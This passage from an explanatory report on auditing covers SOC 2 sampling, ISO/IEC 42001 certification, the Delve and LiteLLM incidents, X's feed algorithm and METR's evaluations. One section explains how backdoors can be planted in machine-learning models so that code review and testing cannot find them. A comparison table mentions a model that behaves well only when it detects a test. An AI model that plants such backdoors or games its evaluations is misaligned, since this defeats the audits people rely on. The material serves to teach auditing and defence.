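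Both reports leave out the cloud provider. METR's platform runs largely on Amazon's servers and OneTrust's on Microsoft's. The auditors did not test the providers' controls and assumed that they worked. METR sensibly reviews Amazon's own audit reports at least once a year, but anyone who relies on METR's report also relies on Amazon's auditors. The same gap could matter at an AI company that keeps its model weights on rented servers.

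What a report covers also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. METR's report covers the platform it uses for real evaluations, but not the "sandboxes" where its developers try things out. An AI company could get a favourable report on its customer-facing service while leaving out the research computers on which it trains its next model. Brundage and colleagues' warning about abstraction errors also applies here.

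Restrictions on use also limit who can rely on the opinion. Schellman addressed its report to OneTrust, OneTrust's customers and partners, and regulators who know enough to understand it. Schellman accepts no duty to anyone else who reads it, including members of the public.

### Sampling and exceptions

Auditors usually cannot examine every action a control is supposed to govern, so they test a sample. Suppose 1,000 people left an AI company during the year, and its policy is to close every leaver's account within a day. The auditor picks 25 of the leavers at random and compares when each person left with when the company closed their account.

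If the company mishandled 10% of the departures, each pick has a 90% chance of looking fine. The chance that all 25 look fine is 0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times:

0.9^25 ≈ 0.07, or about 7%

So the auditor is very likely to catch a failure that common. But if the company mishandled only 2% of departures, the chance of a clean sample is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the auditor would probably find nothing even though 20 former employees had kept their access for too long.

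At a failure rate of about 11%, the chance of 25 clean results in a row is 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 25 results can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean results.

That is enough to show that a control generally works, but an attacker may need only one forgotten account. For some controls, the auditor can use software to check every case instead, for example by comparing the full list of leavers with the full list of active accounts. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* describes compliance tools that can now connect to a client's systems and collect the evidence automatically. The auditor still has to check that the lists are complete, because a contractor who was never in the staff records won't appear in either the sample or the comparison.

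When a test fails, the auditor records an exception and decides whether it is serious enough to affect the opinion. Suppose the company closed one of the 25 accounts three weeks late, but also blocks any account that nobody has used for seven days. The auditor might look at more departures, find that the second control worked, and still give a favourable opinion. If late closures were common and nothing else limited the damage, the auditor should qualify the opinion, which means stating that a criterion was not met.

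An auditor can therefore give a favourable opinion even when the report records failures. Schellman's opinion on OneTrust was favourable, but its report refers to exceptions and to OneTrust's responses to them, and Schellman did not examine those responses. A customer who reads only the opinion would miss this. The tables of tests are often the most useful pages for a customer. How much an exception matters depends on which control failed. A late background check on a new employee is less worrying than a former engineer still being able to copy model weights.

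### ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The standard requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about them, and assess how the systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also monitor the results, audit itself and have senior managers review the management system.

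An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, the testing of AI systems and the information given to users. An organisation doesn't have to adopt them all. It writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out the rest.

Certification has two stages. In stage 1, auditors from a certification body read the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. For the bank with the loan assistant, they would look for a defined scope, a risk assessment and an AI policy. In stage 2, they check whether the bank does what its documents describe. They might ask to see the impact assessment for the assistant, interview the manager responsible for its risks, and follow one applicant's complaint from arrival to resolution.

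Auditors record any failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. A nonconformity is major if it threatens the management system as a whole, for example if the organisation has no process for assessing AI risks. Otherwise it is minor, for example if one review is overdue. The organisation must correct a major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but a plan for correcting a minor one is normally enough. The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year, then repeat the full assessment before renewal.

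The certifiers have their own general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires them to be impartial and bars them from selling a client advice on the management system they certify. In July 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, for certifiers that work on AI management systems. It sets rules for working out how much time an audit needs and requires audit teams to understand AI and its risks. Without that knowledge, auditors used to factories or office networks might be able to check that a risk assessment exists but not whether it makes sense.

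Anthropic obtained its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. Schellman, which issued the certificate, was still supervised, because the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited it as a certifier. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register run by an industry nonprofit, shows an ISO/IEC 42001 record created or renewed in October 2025.

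### What the certificate covers

Anthropic fairly describes its ISO/IEC 42001 certification as independent validation of a framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks" from its AI systems. The certification covers whether Anthropic has a suitable process for testing its models and follows it, not how any model behaves. The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" to verify that systems behave as intended among the framework's key elements, but this does not mean that Schellman tested Claude and found that it behaved as intended.

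Suppose the bank finds that its loan assistant gives less helpful answers to people who write in poor English. It records the risk, names a manager to deal with it, sets a target for improvement and checks progress every quarter. The bank may then satisfy the standard even though the assistant still treats those customers badly and would fail an audit against a fairness threshold.

Still, the certificate is some evidence of how a company's product behaves. A company that looks for problems, records them and assigns people to fix them is more likely to have a product that works as it should than one that does none of this. This evidence is probably weakest for new kinds of failure, because a company can't apply its procedures to a risk that nobody there has thought of.

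A certificate also contains much less information than a SOC 2 report. It usually gives the organisation's name, the scope, the standard and the dates. The auditors' detailed findings go to the company, so a customer can't tell from the certificate how many minor nonconformities the auditors recorded.

### Penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester might send a fake login page to employees, guess a password, or use a flaw in an old program to move from a public website to an internal server. The tester then lists the weaknesses, usually ranked by severity, and advises on how to fix them.

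Auditors for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 don't normally try to break into systems. METR's security commitments, for example, include regular penetration tests, and an auditor could ask for the tester's report and evidence that METR had fixed the flaws. The penetration tester would try to get into the platform, regardless of whether an access policy existed. An auditor can discover that nobody has reviewed access for a year, which a tester might miss if no account is currently open to attack. A tester can show that a control that looked sound to the auditor on paper fails against an ingenious attacker.

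A penetration test that finds no problems gives limited assurance, because testers have a few weeks and an agreed list of targets, and attackers don't have those limits. Penetration testing also differs from red-teaming a model. A penetration tester at an AI company might try to steal the model's weights, whereas a red-teamer might try to persuade the model to explain how to make a poison. The two jobs overlap when a chatbot can read private files or run programs, because tricking it with a message may then be the easiest way into the system.

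### Where security and AI audits overlap

Much of what a security auditor checks also matters to an AI auditor. Access controls and encryption protect the model's weights, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Similar controls protect training data from tampering that could change what the model learns.

Change management and logging also affect whether an AI auditor can trust other evidence. If engineers can alter a model without approval, Monday's test results may not apply to the version customers use on Friday. Without reliable logs, an auditor who hears of a harmful answer can't determine which version gave it or how often similar answers occurred. A good SOC 2 report is therefore a sensible starting point for an AI auditor, provided its scope includes the systems that hold the models.

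But information security is only one of four risk areas that Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover. The others are deliberate misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social effects such as people becoming addicted to chatbots. The table compares how much each review would help with five problems at an AI company, assuming the relevant systems are in scope.

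| Problem | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former engineer can still open the files that hold the model's weights | May find it in a sample of leavers | May find weak oversight of access | May find it if the tester gets hold of the account |
| Staff change the live model without approval | Likely to find it if common | May find it when checking how the company manages changes | Unlikely to find it |
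| Nobody has considered how a new chatbot affects children | Outside the criteria | Should find it | Outside the task |
| The model scores equally good job applicants differently by sex | Outside the criteria | Checks whether the company looks for such problems | Outside the task |
| The model behaves well only when it detects a test | Outside the criteria | Checks the company's testing process, not the model | Outside the task |

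Finding the last two problems requires evidence about the model itself. An auditor could check for bias by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or check for deception by comparing how the model behaves in obvious tests and in realistic work. A company with perfect access controls could still fail both tests, because those controls keep intruders out but don't change how the model behaves.

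SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates can also go out of date. A Type 1 report describes one day, a Type 2 report describes a period that has already ended, and an ISO certificate can be up to three years old. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. Automatic expiry would be hard to combine with a certificate that a sales team shows to every customer, but it suits AI companies because they change their models more often than their procedures for closing accounts.

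### The allegations against Delve

These limits apply even when reviewers do their work properly. The compliance company Delve sells software that collects evidence and prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reviews. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in the post *Delve* (2026) that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to firms that approved reports without proper checks. The allegations concern security reviews, not ISO/IEC 42001.

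Delve denied the claims in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It wrote that it did not issue reports, and that independent licensed auditors tested the controls and reached the conclusions. It said customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve described its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and argued that reports resemble one another because companies use the same standard controls.

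Some of this is reasonable. Two small software companies that use the same cloud provider may well need nearly identical access policies, and a template for board minutes is harmless if a meeting takes place and someone records what happened. Delve's account of its own process is less reassuring, because Delve says it gives customers a draft report to edit before the auditors independently test the controls. Management writes the system description in a SOC 2 report, so an early draft of that part would be normal. Drafting the auditors' findings that early would not be normal, because the auditors would not yet have the evidence for them.

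In a later post with a different tone, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. He said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that touched auditors' work, and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests. He also maintained that the posts attacking Delve contained fabricated claims and came from an attacker who had bought its product under false pretences and stolen its data. If the writer did get the data this way, that is a good reason to question their motives, but the stolen documents could still be genuine. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations remain unproven.

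### The LiteLLM malware incident

LiteLLM, one of the companies connected with Delve, makes software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, days after the allegations appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of this software, which were available for about 40 minutes. TechInformed reports that they collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification at the time, and TechCrunch reported two days after the attack that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work.

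The attack doesn't prove that LiteLLM's report was unreliable. The attackers first compromised Trivy, another company's security scanner, then got in through it because LiteLLM ran it automatically when preparing new releases. A competent auditor could have examined LiteLLM carefully and still given a favourable opinion, since a SOC 2 report is not a guarantee against break-ins.

But LiteLLM's explanation includes weaknesses a security auditor could reasonably have asked about. The company stored long-lived release passwords where the scanner could reach them, and it let the scanner update itself instead of keeping it on a version known to be safe. SOC 2 criteria cover access, software changes and suppliers. Whether an auditor would have raised these points depends on the controls LiteLLM had written and how closely the auditor looked.

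LiteLLM started again with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and promised to find independent auditors. It also brought in Veria Labs to examine its code for vulnerabilities. The work after the March attack, including reports from independent researchers, led LiteLLM to fix several flaws, one of which could let an attacker bypass the login check in some installations. On 21 October 2026, attackers got into the release process again and used it to build, sign and publish another malicious version.

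LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that the company has completed recertification with an independent auditor. The announcement is undated, so the report may have come before or after the October attack. Either way, a customer would need to read the report to learn whether the auditors tested the release process and what they found.

### Relying on someone else's auditor

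The AICPA had concerns about quick SOC 2 reports before the Delve allegations. In February 2026 its *Journal of Accountancy* described software vendors that promised results within weeks or even hours and referred their customers to small accounting firms that signed large numbers of reports. The article doesn't name Delve. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, warned that speed might reduce quality and objectivity. The accountants quoted compete with the fast firms, so they have a commercial interest in the complaint, but the incentives they describe are real. The company under review wants a favourable report quickly and cheaply, and many of its own customers want only to tick a box on a purchasing form.

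Accounting firms check one another's work through peer review. In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file was often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm seems to work suspiciously fast, reviewers may compare about five of its engagements. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for clients with different risks would suggest that the firm had not followed professional standards. This is a good test because a careless firm can make one report look convincing, but would have trouble justifying identical risk assessments for a hospital supplier and an AI company.

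IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies relying on flawed certifications could face legal liability themselves. Customers rarely have five reports to compare, but they can look up the accounting firm and its peer review results, ask how it chose its samples, and check whether its tests went beyond asking staff questions. A customer who receives LiteLLM's new report could begin by checking whether the release process is in scope and whether the period under review includes 21 October.

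## Code review and X's recommendation algorithm

In a code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and looks for defects before the change goes live. An engineer at the bank might write twenty lines of code so that the lending model can score self-employed applicants. A second engineer notices that the program divides an applicant's earnings by the number of months in business, which is zero for somebody who started trading this week. The first engineer fixes the error and the bank adopts the change. Outsiders can review code too, as Veria Labs did when LiteLLM asked it to look for vulnerabilities.

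### Peer review and audit in IEEE 1028

IEEE 1028, an engineering standard for software reviews, distinguishes this kind of reading from an audit by who does it and why. Peer reviewers work for the organisation that develops the software, and they judge its technical content and quality. Auditors come from outside that organisation and must be unbiased. They check whether the software, or the process that produced it, complies with a specification, standard, contract or other criteria.

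The standard also assigns each party a role. An initiator decides that an audit is needed and sets its scope and criteria. A lead auditor plans the work and runs the team. The audited organisation supplies information and later corrects the problems the auditors found. The initiator can be a manager at the audited organisation, a customer or a third party, so the person who orders an audit may well have an interest in the result.

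A peer reviewer and an auditor can notice different things in the same program. If the bank's contract with a data supplier bans using postcodes, an auditor would search the program for them and might miss the division by zero. The peer reviewer would catch that error but might not know about the contract.

A code reviewer reads instructions that people wrote. In a machine-learning system, much of the behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, so it is less clear what a reviewer can find out from the code. The recommendation algorithm of the social network X, formerly Twitter, is a good case for studying this because outsiders have read its code, run experiments on its feed and audited it under European law.

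### Scoring a post with the 2023 weights

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code behind its "For you" feed. For each post that might appear in a user's feed, trained models predicted how likely the user was to do each of ten things, such as like the post, reply to it or report it. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results, and posts with higher totals generally went higher in the feed. No major platform had published such a formula before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

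landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and −369 for a report. The table scores one post with these five weights and leaves out the other five predictions.

| What the user might do | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
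|---|---|---|---|
| Like the post | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Retweet it | 2% | 1 | 0.020 |
| Reply to it | 3% | 13.5 | 0.405 |
| Reply, and the author engages with the reply | 0.4% | 75 | 0.300 |
| Report it | 0.1% | −369 | −0.369 |
| **Total** | | | **0.406** |

A reply counts for as much as 27 likes, and a report cancels out 738 likes. The formula therefore ranks posts higher when they are likely to get replies, unless people are also likely to report them.

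The probabilities in the table are invented because nobody outside Twitter could calculate the real ones. The total depends heavily on them. If the model had predicted a 0.2% chance of a report instead of 0.1%, the total would have fallen to 0.037, less than a tenth of what it was. Doubling the predicted chance of a like would have added only 0.05. Someone who knows all ten weights can't tell where a post will rank without also knowing how the model estimates rare events.

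Twitter did not release the model that makes these estimates. In its announcement, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a 2023 post on Michael Tsai's blog, Twitter said it was withholding the training data and the "model weights" to protect users' safety and privacy. A model learns these weights from records of users' past behavior, unlike the ten weights in the table, which people at Twitter chose for the formula.

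Narayanan described other gaps. Twitter released code for training the models but suggested running it on simulated data, which gives engineers useful practice but teaches them little about what spreads on Twitter. Twitter left out most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, so readers could not learn why the platform quietly demoted some posts. The code also lacked the formula's ten weights, which engineers change often and store separately. Twitter had to publish them in another file, which it had already updated once by the time Narayanan wrote.

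The same problem appears in a later version of that repository. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists 30 weights in that version, each with a permitted range and a default value of zero. The weight for a report can be anything from −20,000 to 0. Taken literally, the defaults would give every post a score of zero.

Researchers who want a working ranker have to train one themselves. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) built a ranker with the published architecture and trained it to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes from 18 features. It used the published weights for the first three but had to choose a weight for quotes, which it set at 2. This is a sensible way to study the formula, but the probabilities come from the paper's model, not X's. Narayanan points out that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained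 on different data with the same algorithm. A faithful copy of the code trained on different data could therefore rank posts quite differently from the original.

### The 2026 releases

On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised that within seven days he would publish all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and that he would repeat this every four weeks. The release came on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI.

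According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X's engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. This makes the code shorter and easier to follow, but a reader learns less from it because behavior the model learned from data isn't written in the code. xAI's documentation for the ranker, *Phoenix* (2026), describes the contents as "example code" with a "sample" transformer. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

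Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) reports that in August X released more of its ranking and filtering code and said it would consider changes proposed by the public. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a formula with about sixty predictions and sixty published weights, which is much fuller than the 2023 formula. A reader would still need the trained model that X runs and the viewing user's history to score a real post.

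### Two experiments on the feed

Researchers can study a feed without seeing any of its code. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023, a month before Twitter published any of the feed's code. For each user, the team collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. It then showed users both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether it was political, how angry its author seemed and whether they wanted to see more like it.

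Comparing the algorithm's choices with recent tweets from accounts the same user follows helps separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own taste. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

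The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (0.24 SD) than tweets in the chronological feed. After reading them, users felt worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall (0.06 SD) but liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and corrected for testing 26 outcomes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

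The sample is a bigger concern, because participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The study also captured a single moment, so it can't show whether the feed changes anyone's opinions over time.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching it off as well as on.

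For people who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on did not measurably change people's party loyalties or their feelings about the two parties. Switching it off had no significant effect on political views.

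The asymmetry may exist because people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways they could not measure.

Browser data from some participants showed what the algorithm had promoted. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share was 32% and 33% respectively.

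None of the ten weights published in 2023 refers to politics or to newspapers. The pattern could come from the learned models, from how users respond to different posts, or from parts of the system that Twitter did not publish. The experiment shows what the whole system did in 2023, which matters most to users, but it can't show which of these caused the pattern, so an engineer would not learn which part to change. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 715 American users, compared the values expressed in posts with how far the feed amplified them. It attributed the mismatch between the amplified values and users' stated values to tensions in engagement itself.

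Milli and colleagues call their study an algorithmic audit. The study was independent and its evidence is strong, but it used the chronological feed as a baseline for comparison, not as a standard that Twitter had to meet. Without a limit on acceptable hostility, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations can't be judged a pass or a fail.

### The audit under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does supply criteria for an audit. It places extra duties on very large online platforms, and Article 37 makes each of them pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months.

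The accounting firm BDO carried out X's second audit, covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. In the resulting report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO used the articles of the act as criteria and aimed for reasonable assurance. X was responsible for interpreting the articles and developing benchmarks where the act gave none, which left the company some influence over the standard it had to meet.

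BDO gave X a "positive" conclusion on all four of these duties concerning its recommender system:

- **Article 27.1:** the terms of service set out the main parameters of the system in plain language.
- **Article 27.2:** the explanation covers which criteria matter most and why.
- **Article 27.3:** users can easily switch between the available versions of the feed.
- **Article 38.1:** at least one version does not rely on profiling the user.

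To reach these conclusions, BDO questioned X's staff, read the terms of service and public documentation, and looked at the home screen, where it found the "For you" and "Following" tabs. This is good evidence that users have a choice of feeds, but weaker evidence on Article 27.2, because a clear explanation can still be wrong. If X's documentation had named likes as the most important signal while the formula gave replies 27 times the weight, a reader would not have noticed the error. BDO's published report does not describe any comparison between the explanation and how the system ranked posts, though it omits some details of the evidence.

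The overall opinion was "negative" because BDO declined to reach a conclusion on ten of the act's provisions. The European Commission was investigating X under those provisions, and BDO had not seen the Commission's evidence or the benchmarks behind the case. BDO wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Someone who saw only the word "negative" could easily assume, wrongly, that BDO had found X in breach.

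The ten provisions include the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate. A platform must consider its recommender system, among other factors, when it does this. The results of the two experiments would have been most relevant to these duties. The audit therefore covered whether X explained its feed and let people leave it, but did not determine whether X had addressed how the feed might affect them.

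X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had been willing to judge this. Its *Independent Audit* (2024) reached negative conclusions on systemic risk while the Commission's investigation was under way. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to judge matters under investigation.

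Albert suspects that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor. Of 19 platforms and search engines, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds. Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. The industry group also has a point that the Commission may hold evidence an auditor has never seen. But if auditors always leave out matters under investigation, the public learns least from an audit when there is most reason for concern. FTI's criticisms were also limited, because they concerned X's assessment of its risks. An auditor doesn't have to measure what a feed does to establish that the company never properly studied it.

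In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties and continued its investigation into systemic risks. X later promised to improve its advertising archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data. An external auditor will check these changes, and this time X must carry out any recommendations in full (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Better access could help people who study the feed from outside. Milli and colleagues collected the chronological tweets for their study through Twitter's data interface, and Narayanan wrote soon afterwards that Twitter had essentially shut down research of that kind.

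### Backdoors that inspection can't find

An auditor with white-box access to X's ranker could read the model weights that the public has never seen. With them, the auditor could run the model on chosen posts and study how it reaches its predictions. But no single weight means "promote angry posts", and for some models there is a mathematical limit to what anyone can learn from the weights.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan model. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's decisions. Anyone with the secret key could alter a few small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and the model would approve it. On ordinary applications, the model would be as accurate as one without a backdoor.

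Their first method works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that reads part of each application as a possible signature and takes over the decision if the signature is valid. A tester who can only submit applications and see the results has no practical way of finding one on which the two models differ. The proof depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them too. The method doesn't hide the signature checker from someone who reads the model, but that reader still could not forge a signature to set it off.

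The second method holds even against someone who sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. In one of them, the model calculates a score for an application *x*:

score(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

The bank approves the loan if the score is positive. The training program picks the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and learns only the weights *wᵢ* from data. A dishonest company picks the *gᵢ* so that they look random but hide a pattern. Adding the key to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a score of −2.1 becomes roughly 2.1.

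Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest one if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. They prove a similar result for another simple network, assuming instead that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data.

A code review would not help the bank here. The company can run the correct training program on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers. Testing the model on past applications would not help either, because none of them contains the key.

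The result does not show that X's ranker has a backdoor, or that nobody could find one if it did. The white-box proof doesn't extend to a large transformer that learns all its layers from data. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoor would survive further training, though they show that a company can make the signature version survive it. A weakness of the white-box version is that anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any application.

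An auditor should therefore look at how the developer trained the model as well as at the finished product. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or require proof that the company generated them fairly and ran the agreed program. Such proofs take much more computation than ordinary training. They are also harder to arrange when the bank is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers, because the bank may not know which program to agree to. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the model scores it, which can mask a small change. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the change could be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

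### Faults that are easier to find in the code

Code review is still worthwhile for learned systems, because people write the programs that train, test and run them, and some mistakes in those programs are hard to see from outside. Readers of Twitter's 2023 code found several oddities within weeks, including a label called "author_is_elon". A comment on *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* noted that Musk had tweeted about having the label removed and seemed not to have known about it. A reader can follow the label through the code to see what it does. Its presence alone doesn't prove that the feed favoured Musk, since a program can label posts just to count them.

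Another reader, pashanomics, noticed in *Twitter Algorithm Review* that a simpler ranking program gave likes and retweets more weight than replies, the reverse of the main formula. Narayanan found that the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. He warned that this did not mean the posts reached two to four times as many readers, because a score affects reach only through how users respond.

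Some features would be very hard to detect in an experiment. *A Code-Level Audit of X* describes an option that randomly adjusts the formula's weights for each user each day. An experimenter who averaged results over thousands of people would probably mistake its effects for ordinary variation. The option is off by default, and the code can't show whether X has turned it on.

A more common fault is a data leak, such as the target leakage that the Dutch auditors ask about, in which a model learns from information it won't have in real use. *will it bang* is a public model that predicts how well a tweet will do, and its developers describe a leak that is easy to miss. A model might use an author's average likes on earlier tweets to predict how the next one will do. If the developers downloaded all the like counts months later, the average includes likes that arrived after the next tweet went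 out. The test data would contain the same leak, so the model would score well in testing and then do worse on new tweets. A reviewer can catch the mistake by reading the line that calculates the average and asking when the like counts were collected.

Reviewers can also spot a performance measure that hides a model's failures. If one viewing in 1,000 leads to a report, a model that never predicts a report is right 99.9% of the time. Under the 2023 formula, that model would remove the heaviest penalty from every post, however offensive. The accuracy figure alone would not reveal the problem, but a reviewer who read the test program could see that it never checked how many actual reports the model had predicted.

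A code review can find unsafe file loading. Developers often save models in a Python format called pickle, and a pickle file can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens it. If an engineer downloads such a file from a stranger, the commands could copy the company's passwords while the model still gives normal answers. A reviewer who finds the line that opens the file can ask where the file came from and whether the team could switch to a format that stores only numbers.

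## Model evaluation and METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview

As with X's ranker, reading a language model's code won't show what the model can do, such as whether it could repair a broken database or write malicious software. A model evaluator therefore gives the model tasks like these and sees what it does.

METR, the nonprofit whose SOC 2 report covers its platform for such tests, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It had limited time and estimated a "50% time horizon" of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Roughly, this means the model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR added the result to its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026. On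 the same day, it added a warning that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes about a day, requires the model to build a program that plays an unfamiliar board game expertly. Each task is self-contained and has a clear definition of success, so software can score the result. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer.

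METR measures a model in four steps:

1. **Time people on the tasks.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work fast. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in four and nine hours, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates from experts or times from its own quality checks.
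2. **Run the model.** METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools such as a command line. After some practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults, the model attempts each of the main tasks six times.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It uses a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, and fits it to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen.
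4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

For a model with a horizon of *h* hours, the curve gives this chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

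The slope, *b*, sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The table uses a horizon of 16 hours and an invented slope of 0.6.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. The exponent then equals the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. A company that needs its software to work four times out of five should therefore use about three hours as the model's time horizon.

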